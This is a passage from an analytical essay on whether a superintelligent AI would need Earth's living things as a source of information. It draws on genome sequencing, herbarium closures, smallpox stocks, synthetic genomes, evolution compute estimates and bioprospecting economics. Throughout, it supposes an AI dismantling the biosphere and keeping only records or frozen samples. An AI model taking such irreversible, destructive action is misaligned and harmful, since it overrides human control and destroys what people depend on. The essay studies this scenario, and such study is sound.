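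| Variation within species | The genomes of many individuals | Which new mutations arise and spread |
| Microbes that nobody has grown | Genomes pieced together from soil or seawater | What the microbes do when conditions change |
| Gene regulation | Which genes are active in each cell at that moment | How this changes with heat, hunger or infection |
| Development | The arrangement of cells in embryos of every age | How an embryo copes with damage |
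| Learned behaviour | The brain structures that store it, if the scan is fine enough | How animals pass it on and alter it |
| Ecological interaction | Which species live on, in or beside which others | What happens after a drought or the loss of a predator |

Today's sequencing projects reduce some of this variation on purpose. In *Generating eukaryotic reference genome assemblies*, Howe, Agius and colleagues (2026) recommend building each species' genome from a single individual. When one animal is too small to supply enough DNA, they suggest mating brothers with sisters for several generations before pooling animals, which gives a cleaner sequence by reducing the natural differences between them. The choice of tissue also affects which DNA is recorded. Songbirds have a chromosome that exists only in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, so a blood sample would miss it.

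The gap for microbes is closing faster. Researchers can often reconstruct essentially complete genomes from environmental samples without growing anything in a laboratory, the microbiologist Jill Banfield says in an announcement by the sequencing company PacBio (2026). According to the same announcement, closely related strains can do different things, so one genome per species is a poor guide to what microbes can do. Fungi are further behind. The Earlham Institute's *New global analysis reveals huge gaps in fungal genomics* reports that most of the fungal kingdom remains unexplored.

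A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have the same genome but regulate its genes differently. To work out what a genome does, biologists like to have RNA, the copies that cells make of active genes, from several tissues and life stages. Blaxter and colleagues think this is unlikely to be possible for most species, because collectors rarely find every stage and many animals are too small to dissect. A superintelligence with better instruments could presumably do it.

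Learned behaviour may be harder to record. Between 2001 and 2015, conservationists in ultralight aircraft led captive-bred whooping cranes from Wisconsin to Florida, because the young birds had no experienced adults to show them the way. The route was not in their genome. A wild crane's brain must store something about its migration route, but nobody can yet read that from a brain scan.

With a perfect scan of the biosphere, a perfect grasp of physics and enough computing power, an AI could simulate most of what is in the last column of the table. But storing that scan would take far more atoms than the AI would gain by dismantling the biosphere. DNA stores a bit in fewer than 50 atoms, and even at that density, a record with only one bit for every atom in the biosphere could weigh nearly 50 times as much as the biosphere.

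Compression would help, since nobody needs the exact position of each water molecule in a leaf. But the AI would have to choose what to leave out, and nobody knows in advance which results will matter. An AI that studied nature for longer before dismantling it would choose better, but it would still have to discard information before learning what it would later want to know.

### The Earth BioGenome Project

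The Earth BioGenome Project, an international network founded in 2018, comes closest to attempting such a record. It aims to sequence all 1.67 million named species of eukaryotes in ten years. Phase I, which began in 2021, was meant to produce about 10,000 genomes in three years. Phase II should add 150,000 species in four years, and Phase III the rest.

The Earth BioGenome Project's *EBP Dashboard* counts 6,619 publicly available genomes that meet the project's standards, more than half of them from its own members. The project's home page, *Creating a new foundation for biology*, gives a figure approaching 10,000 for Phase I, which may include unfinished work. Either figure is well under 1% of named species, and only a small minority of species have been named. Members produced about 50 genomes a month in 2023, but Phase II needs more than 3,000.

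The cost per genome is falling quickly. The first Phase I genomes cost about $28,000 each, and the Phase II target is around $6,100, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the Earth BioGenome Project is building a digital library of life* (2025). Blaxter and colleagues estimate $3.9 billion for most of the named species, or roughly $2,300 per genome. They expect the cost of collecting specimens to fall much more slowly, and many species have been found only once.

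Harris Lewin, who chairs the project's executive council, argues that "as the biodiversity crisis gathers pace, so must our sequencing". For a species that is about to die out, a genome is much better than nothing. But the project does not treat its sequences as replacements for the organisms. Blaxter and colleagues say that storing physical samples is critical for future analyses, and they want living cell lines from endangered species wherever possible. Howe and colleagues ask laboratories to deposit their inbred cultures in collections for later work. They also want to improve low-quality genomes later, which is easier if somebody has kept the organism.

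On a small scale, though, the project already destroys some of the specimens it records. Sequencing can use up an entire specimen, and Blaxter and colleagues want better three-dimensional images to serve as a "digital voucher" for specimens that no longer exist. Biologists accept the loss of one beetle because others of its species remain. They seem to treat a copy as a replacement for an individual but not for the last source of new samples.

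### The Duke herbarium

A herbarium is a physical record of nature, a collection of pressed plants and other dried specimens. Duke University's held more than 825,000 specimens, gathered over a century. On 13 February 2024, Susan Alberts, the dean of natural sciences, told the herbarium's associated faculty that it would close and that its specimens would have to go elsewhere.

The Duke Chronicle's *Faculty allege decision to close Duke Herbarium motivated by departmental competition* (2024) reports that the university estimated better facilities and endowed positions would cost at least $25 million, or about $30 per specimen. Alberts said that hosting the collection properly would come "at the expense of many other urgent and strategic priorities". This argument from opportunity cost can hold even if the specimens are valuable. Mohamed Noor, a Duke biologist, said in WFAE's *One herbarium's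 thorny future* (2024) that what the department studied in the last hundred years should not dictate what it studies in the next hundred.

Kathleen Pryer, then the herbarium's director, disputed the $25 million, saying that nobody had endowed herbarium faculty before. In WRAL's *Researchers call on Duke University to reconsider its herbarium closure*, she says that Duke's library has the same books as Yale's and Harvard's, whereas every herbarium specimen is unique. Other critics feared that Duke would split up the collection. In a letter quoted in the Arnold Arboretum's *Hope in the Herbarium*, the American Institute of Biological Sciences warned that splitting it up would disrupt its historical context and leave people unsure where specimens had gone.

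At the end of August 2026, Duke and the nearby University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) announced that UNC would take Duke's entire herbarium. WFDD's *UNC and Duke herbaria to merge in Chapel Hill* (2026) says the specimens will move into a former child development centre by 2027. UNC wants to build a research centre for the combined collection of about 1.7 million specimens, but still has to raise the $100 million for it. Pryer praised UNC for the rescue and called Duke's conduct "dereliction". She added that without new curators and faculty, the result would be only the country's third-largest pile of specimens.

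Even the administrators who closed the herbarium said they wanted to preserve the specimens, and they disagreed with Pryer about who should pay. Digital copies were a supplement to the specimens. In allAfrica's *Africa's Herbarium Collections Are a Scientific Treasure*, plant taxonomists explain that digitizing a specimen means photographing it in high resolution, typing up its label and converting the place name into coordinates. This saves travel and protects fragile sheets from handling, and the taxonomists present it as a way to make collections more useful.

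Some original specimens also held information that earlier copies would have missed. Botanists long assumed that RNA breaks down in dried plants within hours. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Pressed plants reveal living genetic messages, decades later* describes how Alexa Tyszka, Joe Walker and their collaborators extracted usable RNA from museum specimens. Anyone who had sequenced the DNA, photographed the sheets and thrown them away would have lost the RNA without knowing it was there. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes because it would know more about what dried leaves can contain, but it could still be confident and wrong, as botanists were about RNA.

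People do lose originals, mostly through neglect. The Arnold Arboretum reports that 92 herbaria have closed and nearly 800 have stopped answering enquiries, while more than 600 new ones have registered since 2016.

### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox is a harder test because nobody wants the virus for its own sake. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the only acknowledged stocks of the virus are in one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia. In the early 1990s researchers published the virus's complete genome of about 186,000 letters, which takes up less than 50 kilobytes at two bits a letter.

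According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the WHO had planned to destroy the smallpox virus stocks in 1993 but postponed this under pressure from the United States and other rich countries. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, set another date in 1996 and later postponed that too. In May 2002, the Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* authorized "further, temporary, retention" because the research programme would not finish by the end of the year.

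By 2011, when KFF summarized the debate, "destructionists" argued that the world would be safer without the smallpox virus, while "retentionists" wanted to keep it for research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Iran led the countries calling for destruction. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011), Iran argued that the virus could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now make vaccines and drugs without it. The United States and Russia wanted to postpone the question for five years, and the Assembly postponed it for three.

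Every decision so far has favored the retentionists. The WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which also oversees sequencing of the virus, advised by consensus to keep the stocks, partly to help with mpox, a related disease. The World Health Assembly agreed in 2024 and plans to revisit the matter by 2029. In April and May 2026, a WHO team inspected the American laboratory, which still held its stock.

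For more than thirty years, governments have had the sequence of a virus that killed huge numbers of people, and good reasons to destroy the virus itself, yet they have kept it. This is fairly strong evidence that a sequence alone doesn't satisfy people who expect to ask further questions. Politics may be part of the reason, since neither of the two countries that hold the virus would want to be the only one without it.

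But the history of smallpox also supports the view that an AI would dismantle nature. Humanity deliberately wiped out smallpox in the wild and kept a few samples in freezers, which most governments seem to consider enough for research. An AI that treated all life the same way would keep frozen samples and eliminate life in the wild.

### Rebuilding life from the record

A record would be a much better substitute for the biosphere if the AI could use it to recreate living things. If the AI dismantled a forest and a century later had a question about mosses that the record didn't answer, it could grow some moss and study it.

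Scientists can already do a small part of this. In 2010 a team made the first bacterium with a working synthetic genome, about a million letters long, according to The Scientist's *Five More Synthetic Yeast Chromosomes Completed*. The next big target was baker's yeast, a eukaryote with a genome of around 12 million letters. The Biologist's *Synthesising success* reports that an international project that began in 2006 has now finished synthetic versions of all 16 of its chromosomes. These are edited versions of the natural chromosomes. The project removed some of the apparently useless DNA and moved the genes for one type of molecule to a new, seventeenth chromosome.

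After building the synthetic yeast chromosomes separately, researchers still had to combine them in one working cell. When NYU Langone's *Researchers assemble nine synthetic yeast chromosomes* appeared in 2023, they had put six and a half into one cell. Hugh Goold, who led the work on the last chromosome, says in *How to build a genome* (2026) that many of the intermediate cells were unfit and difficult to grow. Small errors and well-meant edits can make a cell sick, and finding the one responsible takes a lot of testing.

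Work on larger genomes has barely started. An average genome of a billion letters is more than 80 times as long as yeast's. Researchers at Macquarie University and their partners recently began building the first synthetic chromosome for a crop. *First phase of synthetic human genome project successfully completes* (Moran, 2025) reports that Britain's Synthetic Human Genome project completed its first phase in December 2025. The team moved human chromosomes into mouse stem cells without damaging them, and plans to replace the human DNA there with synthetic DNA. *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, says that a complete synthetic genome still needs considerable work.

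Length is probably an easier problem for a superintelligence than the genome's dependence on a working cell. To make a protein from a gene, a cell needs ribosomes, which translate genetic code into proteins, as well as enzymes, energy and a membrane to hold everything together. The genome contains instructions for making ribosomes, but it takes working ribosomes to follow them. Every cell inherits its first set from the cell it came from.

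All of the projects above therefore relied on living cells. The 2010 team put its synthetic genome into a bacterium of a related species, and the yeast researchers replaced the natural DNA of living yeast piece by piece. Animals require more than a living cell. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died in 2000, and in 2003 scientists cloned her from frozen skin cells. Although they had her complete genome in an intact nucleus, a far better starting point than a digital file, they still needed eggs from domestic goats and a living surrogate mother. The kid died of a lung defect within minutes.

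An AI might one day assemble a working cell from non-living parts, but it would need a record of those parts too. Keeping some cells would be simpler. One gram of frozen material from each of ten million species would weigh ten tonnes, while the biosphere weighs about two trillion tonnes. The need for a living cell is therefore a good reason not to rely on digital records alone, but a weak reason not to dismantle nearly everything else. Frozen cells would let the AI restart many single-celled species and perhaps plants. For cranes, it would also need a way to hatch them and someone to teach them the migration route.

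The AI can only find out whether its archive is good enough by restoring something from it and comparing the result with the original. For bacteria that might take days. An oak takes decades to produce a full crop of acorns, so testing a restored oak wood could take most of a century, however fast the AI thinks. A cautious AI would leave the original wood standing until the test ended, but it might see no need to keep any other oak woods.

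## How long would it take to redo evolution's experiments?

Living things build proteins by stringing together 20 kinds of amino acid. A chain of 100, which is short for a protein, can have 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, different sequences. Biologists use the term "sequence space" for the set of all possible sequences of a given length. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could make one copy of each sequence in the three days guessed at in 2008, or in any other length of time.

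Evolution never came close to doing that either. To estimate how many sequences life has tried, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, set an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit they took 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria, gave each of them 10,000 genes, and supposed that every gene turned into a completely new one every year for four billion years. That makes 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> sequences. For the lower limit they counted a billion bacterial species with a thousand genes each and got 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. (This figure needs every gene to change once a year. Their text has only one gene per species changing, which would give a thousandth as many.)

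If each protein were 100 amino acids long, making one molecule of every sequence in the lower estimate would take about 73 grams of protein. The upper estimate would take 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms, or about 1% of the Moon's mass.

Dryden and colleagues also argue that 10<sup>130</sup> greatly exaggerates the search, because most positions in a protein will accept many different amino acids. Thousands of bacterial enzymes have a part that recognizes a short stretch of DNA, for example, and these parts have almost no sequence in common even though there are few short stretches to recognize. The number of functionally distinct proteins depends heavily on how much of the sequence matters:

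| What has to be right | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Every amino acid in a chain of 100 | 10<sup>130</sup> |
| Every amino acid in a chain of 50, enough for some working parts of proteins | 10<sup>65</sup> |
| Only whether each of 100 amino acids attracts or repels water | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| The same, but only for the 33 on the surface | 10<sup>10</sup> |

The last two numbers are below the upper limit on what life has tried. Dryden and colleagues conclude that life may have explored all of the space that matters, and that a rerun of evolution would produce similar proteins. If so, nature's catalogue of proteins is nearly complete and therefore a better record. But useful proteins would also be common, so an AI without the catalogue could find its own fairly quickly.

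Other biologists think the search has barely begun. *Percolation in protein sequence space* accepts the upper limit of 10<sup>43</sup> but compares it with the 10<sup>400</sup> possible sequences of a medium-sized protein. On this view, evolution succeeded because working proteins lie next to other working proteins, so mutations can lead from one to the next. According to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, engineers likewise start with a protein that already does the desired job slightly and search similar sequences, so they need such a protein before they can begin.

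One laboratory result suggests that blind search can sometimes work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families that did, and estimated that about one random sequence in 100 billion could. But binding to a common molecule is a simple function. Good enzymes need particular amino acids in particular places, so they are presumably much rarer, though nobody knows by how much.

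### Replaying evolution in a computer

An AI might prefer to run the search as a calculation. The best-known estimate of what this would take comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. One of its benchmarks, the "evolution anchor", is the computation that all animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm:

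10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> operations

At 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of AI chips in the mid-2020s, the whole calculation would take 10<sup>29</sup> joules.

| Power supply | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One terawatt, about a twentieth of humanity's energy use | 3 billion years |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 3 days |
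| The Sun's whole output | 4 minutes |

So three days is about right for an AI that already has a small part of a Dyson swarm. Finishing that fast would take three million times as much power as the Earth absorbs in sunlight, which an AI that had only just left the laboratory would not have. Even with chips a thousand times more efficient, the one-terawatt computer would take three million years.

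Cotra did not think building a capable AI would require this much computation. Natural populations were far larger than a well-designed search would need, and luck often decided which animals survived. The computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level, would cover about a hundredth of a second of animal history on Cotra's figures.

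The estimate is much too low for the biosphere's molecules, though, because it counts only brains and so leaves out chemistry. Bacteria, plants and fungi have no neurons, so the total includes none of their evolution, such as the search that produced the heat-stable enzyme in *Thermus aquaticus*.

Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and that this could make it wrong by many orders of magnitude. A commenter on the forum version replied that good graphics might be enough. Ten billion graphics cards, one for each human-sized creature, would do about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second, or half of what Cotra allowed for the brains. That may be a fair answer if the aim is to evolve intelligence, but it doesn't help an AI looking for enzymes,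 because rendering a leaf doesn't simulate the enzymes in it.

Simulating real molecules takes vastly more work. A standard program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and starts again. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds. A bacterium has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> atoms. At a thousand operations per atom per step, which is on the low side, one second of its life takes

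10<sup>11</sup> atoms × 1,000 operations × 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps = 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations

The one-terawatt computer would take 14 hours to simulate that second, and nearly two years to simulate the 20 minutes in which the bacterium could divide once. Simulating 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria for four billion years would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> years, even if the computer used the Sun's whole output.

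Adding processors would not fix this, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced. If each step took a millionth of a second, which is about the best that specialized machines do even for a single protein in water, simulating one second of a bacterium's life would take 16 years.

These programs also usually treat chemical bonds as springs that never break, but enzymes work by making and breaking bonds. Simulating these reactions requires calculating how the electrons behave. The computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and the approximations chemists use instead still take far more computation per atom than the spring model.

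An engineer seldom needs this much detail. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating the folding. But it learned this shortcut from the known shapes of proteins, most of them natural, and from families of related natural sequences.

### Experiments that have to wait

Extra laboratories can shorten a search only if the experiments can run side by side. Roughly,

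time needed = steps that must happen in order + (work that can be divided ÷ number of laboratories)

A test of whether a drug slows ageing in mice takes two or three years, and using more mice doesn't shorten it. An abandoned field takes a century or more to become mature forest, because the first plants change the soil and shade for the ones that follow. An AI could learn a great deal by studying a million fields at once, but it couldn't see them become mature forest any sooner.

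Evolution by natural selection is also slow. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. After three days, *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes would have gone through only 216 generations, so an AI rerunning evolution in flasks would still be waiting for the first such mutation to spread.

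An engineer who can recognize a good mutation doesn't have to wait for it to spread, and so can skip much of the four billion years that evolution took. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of five genes that are useful only in combination. If each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can hardly favour the combination. An engineer can put all five into one cell. They also point out that evolution can't redesign anything from scratch. A nerve in the giraffe runs all the way down the neck and back up because the same nerve took a direct route in fish.

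The harder disagreement is about the physical experiments an engineer would still need. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these would slow a superintelligence much, and they expect it to think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

A project with ten rounds, each consisting of three months of thinking and two weeks of laboratory work, would take people almost three years. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish all the thinking in about two hours, but the laboratory work would still take 140 days, so the whole project would go only about seven times faster. To finish in three days, the AI would have to speed up the tests or use far fewer rounds.

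A superintelligence could probably do some of both. It would learn more from each measurement, and could choose designs in which the unpredictable details don't matter, just as a tap works even though nobody can predict the swirls in the pipe. It could also prepare later experiments before the earlier results come in, but the number of possibilities to prepare for grows quickly. If each of ten rounds can turn out in ten ways, there are ten billion possible sequences of results.

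Long experimentation is most likely to be needed for molecular machinery unlike anything in nature. Existing data may not contain the information needed to design it, just as physicists could not have worked out what happens in a particle accelerator by thinking about falling apples. Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments a new kind of molecular machine would take. Variations on known proteins may need only one or two, because the biosphere has already supplied the data.

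### Lenski's twelve flasks

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into twelve flasks to see whether evolution would repeat itself. Each day someone moves 1% of every population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Lenski's team froze samples every 500 generations. The experiment has run for more than 75,000 generations.

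Many changes did repeat. All twelve populations evolved to grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor, and all lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that their flasks don't contain.

The main exception was the ability to eat citrate. The liquid contains plenty of it, but *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one flask began to eat it. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting that population from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate-eaters evolved again in 17 of the replays, all of which began with samples from generation 20,000 or later. Trillions of cells of the original ancestor produced none. An earlier mutation, of no obvious importance at the time, seems to have made the new ability easier to evolve.

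This is good evidence for contingency, the dependence of evolution's results on chance events. It need not contradict Dryden and colleagues, who see no role for contingency at the molecular level, because the citrate-eaters had not evolved a new protein. *E. coli* already had a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, and an accidental duplication placed a copy beside a switch that works in the presence of oxygen. Evolution may therefore produce similar proteins each time, even if which organisms use them, and when, varies.

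The citrate result took 15 years. Even at 20 minutes per generation, 31,500 generations would take over 14 months. But in 2016 a group at the University of Idaho deliberately bred bacteria to eat citrate by giving them little else to eat, and succeeded within 100 generations, sometimes in as few as 12. The group attributed the long wait to the conditions in Lenski's experiment. Their result shows that a search can go much faster when somebody knows what to look for. But the Idaho group also knew that the ability was possible, and an AI exploring unfamiliar chemistry often wouldn't know that about what it was looking for.

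Lenski's team could run the replays only because it had kept living samples in a freezer. Nobody in 1998 could have known which mutation from generation 20,000 would matter later.

### What AI models have learned from nature

Since about 2020, biologists have built AI models that learn from DNA and protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, by predicting missing or upcoming letters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on nine trillion letters of DNA, from bacteria to people. ESM3 is a similar model for proteins, trained on 2.78 billion of them, according to McKay's *EvolutionaryScale Emerges from Stealth with ESM3*. Its makers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, and estimated that natural evolution would need 500 million years to produce that much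 difference. The subtitle of Biohub's *ESM3*, "Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model", refers to this estimate.

In May 2026, Biohub released a successor, ESMC, with tools for designing proteins that stick to a chosen target (Biohub, 2026). Northwestern University's *Biohub releases a world model of protein biology* (2026) reports that an accompanying atlas covers 6.8 billion proteins.

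A third family, EDEN, comes from the company Basecamp Research and its partners. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) trained the largest version on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA, much of it from soil, water and other environments. The data included more than a million species new to science.

Training the EDEN models took up to 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the efficiency assumed above, one terawatt would supply enough energy for this in two seconds, compared with three billion years for the evolution anchor. The two figures measure different things, one concerning molecules and the other brains, but they give a fair idea of how much work a learner can avoid by starting with the results of evolution's experiments.

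The designs don't just look good on a screen. Several groups have made them and tested them:

| Model | What it designed | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria | 16 of 285 |
| Evo 2 | DNA that is more accessible in one type of human cell than in another | 4 of 24 |
| EDEN | Short proteins that kill bacteria | 32 of 33 |
| EDEN | Enzymes that insert DNA at a chosen place | 53.6% or 63.2% |

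The results for Evo 2 come from Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). The virus has only 11 genes, and the designers first gave the model extra training on thousands of related viruses. A success rate of 5.6% is high enough to replace many rounds of trial and error with one. If each design has an independent 5.6% chance of working, a batch of 50 has a 94% chance of containing at least one that works.

EDEN designed each DNA-inserting enzyme from just 30 letters of its target site. Munsamy and colleagues report an overall success rate of 63.2% in their summary and 53.6% in the main text. Some of the best enzymes shared as little as 52% of their sequence with the natural enzyme they were meant to resemble. None of these designs is a finished medicine, and EDEN's most ambitious product, a microbial community of 9,067 species, exists only in a computer.

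The Arc Institute also accidentally tested how much these models depend on data from nature. For safety, it left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data. The model then did worse on human viruses, and when testers prompted it to write these viruses' proteins, the results were "effectively random". Training on nine trillion letters of other DNA had not enabled it to work out the missing part. Evo 2 is far from a superintelligence, but this is what one would expect if natural sequences contain information that a learner can't easily get elsewhere.

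### Whether more natural variety helps

A few well-studied species might be enough for an AI, and none of this shows that it would need millions. Several groups have tested, more or less directly, whether a few are enough by changing the models' training data.

*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 otherwise identical models, each trained on a public database of protein sequences as it stood in a different year, from 2011 to 2024. Each model predicted which mutations would damage a protein, and Spinner and colleagues compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. The models improved overall and had not reached a ceiling, but they got worse between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained a billion sequences. Many of the sequences added to the database closely resembled existing ones.

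Laboratory data helped much more. The best model scored 0.38 on average from natural sequences alone. When Spinner and colleagues added measurements for a tenth of the mutations in each set, the score rose to 0.52. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, a single laboratory experiment improved predictions about as much as a decade of new sequences, and a model with data from two experiments beat every model that had only sequences. An AI with a good laboratory might soon learn more from its own tests than from the next million species.

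In Basecamp Research's *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, Munsamy and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on 350 billion letters of environmental DNA from either a public collection or Basecamp's own, which is more varied. The smallest model did better with the public data, while the largest did better with Basecamp's. A tenfold increase in scale cut the prediction error by about 10% with the public data and 12.5% with Basecamp's (scaling exponents of 0.047 and 0.058).

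This is weaker evidence for variety than it looks, because Basecamp's pieces of DNA were also more than four times as long (about 18,000 letters compared with 4,000), and Munsamy and colleagues think the extra length may explain the difference. Basecamp also has a commercial interest in the answer, though it is spending its own money on that view. Fortune's *Basecamp Research gathered genomic data from 100 million species* (2026) reports that the company plans to collect DNA from more than 100 million species at thousands of sites.

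Other models use the record by comparing related species. *RAGenome* (Marin, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from the aligned genomes of 100 vertebrates. The model scored 0.60 at finding genes, up from 0.45 for earlier models of its kind, with a fraction of the usual training. Such comparisons need many relatives of the same species, including ones with no remarkable chemistry of their own.

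### Proteins that nature never made

Evolution has also left many possible proteins untried. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* argues that evolution has explored only proteins similar to a limited number of ancestral ones. The laboratory behind the paper has spent three decades making proteins unrelated to those ancestors. Its method sets only which positions hold water-attracting or water-repelling amino acids, and chance determines which amino acid of that type goes in each position. Many of the resulting proteins fold into stable shapes, some bind metals, and some speed up chemical reactions. A few keep bacteria alive when the bacteria are missing a gene they need.

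This success partly supports Dryden and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern matters more than the exact sequence, but it counts against their other conclusion, that life may already have tried everything useful.

*The Dayhoff Atlas*, by Yang, Alamdari and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of natural and invented data. They trained protein models on different collections, had each model generate new proteins, and tested how many of them *E. coli* could produce. *E. coli* produced 27.6% of the proteins from a model trained on a standard collection of natural proteins. Training on a far more varied collection, with billions of sequences from soil, seawater and guts, raised this to 34.5%. The best result, 51.7%, came from a model also trained on artificial sequences, written to fit about 240,000 computer-designed protein shapes. More than 83,000 of those shapes were folds that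 natural proteins don't have.

In this test, adding invented variety helped more than adding natural variety. The test has limits, because a protein that a bacterium can produce may still do nothing useful, and the model that did best had started from a slightly different natural collection. The software that designs such shapes is also generally trained on natural proteins. This suggests that a superintelligence might need nature's record most at the beginning, to learn how proteins work, and much less once it could invent and test its own examples.

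## How much is more information from nature worth?

Even if a superintelligence still had something to learn from nature, it might learn most of it from a small part. Whether it preserved the forests for their information would then depend on how much it would lose by destroying one more of them, or all but a few. Environmental economists have worked on a human version of this question since the 1990s. Drug companies search wild plants, animals and microbes for useful chemicals, a practice economists call bioprospecting, and some conservationists hoped it would pay to protect the places they searched.

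### One more species

*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) argued that the payments would be very modest. In its model, a company looking for a drug tests species one at a time. Each species has the same small chance of supplying the drug, and the search stops at the first success because the drug only needs to be discovered once. An extra species therefore helps only if all the others fail.

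Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, give the simplest version, which leaves out the cost of testing. Apart from a discount for delay, it is

value of one more species = p × R × (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Here p is the chance that a species supplies the drug, R is what the drug is worth, and n is the number of species the company already has. For a drug worth $100 million, the formula gives these values for the next species:

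| Species already available | If 1 in 1,000 has the drug | If 1 in 10,000 has it | If 1 in 1,000,000 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $36,770 | $9,048 | $99.90 |
| 10,000 | $4.52 | $3,679 | $99.00 |
| 100,000 | under a cent | $0.45 | $90.48 |
| 1,000,000 | under a cent | under a cent | $36.79 |

If the drug is common in nature, the company will almost certainly find it without the extra species. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a plain-language account from Resources for the Future, where Simpson worked, gives the example of caffeine, which is in both coffee and tea. If the drug is rare, the extra species almost certainly doesn't have it. With a million species available, another one is worth at most about $37, whatever the value of p.

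Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson, Sedjo and Reid used: 250,000 plant species, a $450 million payoff from a success, a $3,600 cost per test, and a hit rate of 12 in a million. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid chose that hit rate because it maximizes the value of one more species. With these figures, one more species is worth about $90 in a single search, or about $9,400 if there are 10.52 searches a year forever and the discount rate is 10%.

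But biologists have found that the number of species in a region grows roughly with the fourth root of its area, so clearing a little land eliminates very few of them. In western Ecuador, the richest of the 18 regions in the study, preserving one more hectare saves about 1/460 of a species. That makes the hectare worth about $21 to the drug companies, and the owner can easily earn more by farming it.

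Simpson and Sedjo also asked whether faster testing would raise these values. It helps a little, because the payoff comes sooner. But even with instant testing, some other species may supply the drug first, so the gain is limited. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence.

### Knowing where to look

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, object that nobody searches at random. Plants can't run away from insects, so they tend to have more elaborate chemical defences than animals do. One team found an anticoagulant good enough for human trials after screening the venom of only 70 species of snake. A species that looks promising can be valuable even when other species are plentiful, because it may save a company from screening the others.

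Suppose a test costs $1,000, and there is an endless supply of ordinary species that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of supplying the drug. Finding it takes 1,000 tests on average and costs $1 million. Now add one promising species with a 1 in 10 chance. The company tests it first for $1,000, and nine times out of ten still has to spend the million, so the average cost falls to $901,000. The promising species has saved it $99,000. In general,

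saving = cost of a test × (chance for the promising species ÷ chance for an ordinary one − 1)

This formula doesn't include the value of the drug. As long as the drug is worth looking for, increasing its value doesn't make the promising species more valuable, because the company would eventually find the drug anyway.

| What changes | Value of the promising species |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $99,000 |
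| A test costs $10 | $990 |
| The promising species has a 1 in 2 chance | $499,000 |
| Ordinary species have a 1 in 100 chance | $9,000 |

Using this approach, Rausser and Small valued a hectare of western Ecuador at $9,177, more than 400 times the earlier figure. That would pay for conservation in some places, and the result seemed to show that scientific knowledge makes nature much more valuable.

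Costello and Ward found that knowing where to look had almost nothing to do with the increase. They took Rausser and Small's own numbers and had the company search in random order, which still gave $8,836. Testing the least promising land first gave $8,455. Nearly all of the gap came from other assumptions:

| What Rausser and Small did differently | Effect on the value |
|---|---|
| Counted 39,605 species in the 18 regions, not 250,000 worldwide | × 12.5 |
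| Assumed that species grow in proportion to area | × 4 |
| Assumed 26.43 searches a year, not 10.52 | × 2.5 |
| Assumed a cost of about $914 per species, not $3,600 | × 2.5 |
| Made a small mistake in discounting | × 1.1 |
| Let regions differ in promise | × 1.2 |
| Tested the most promising land first | × 1.04 |

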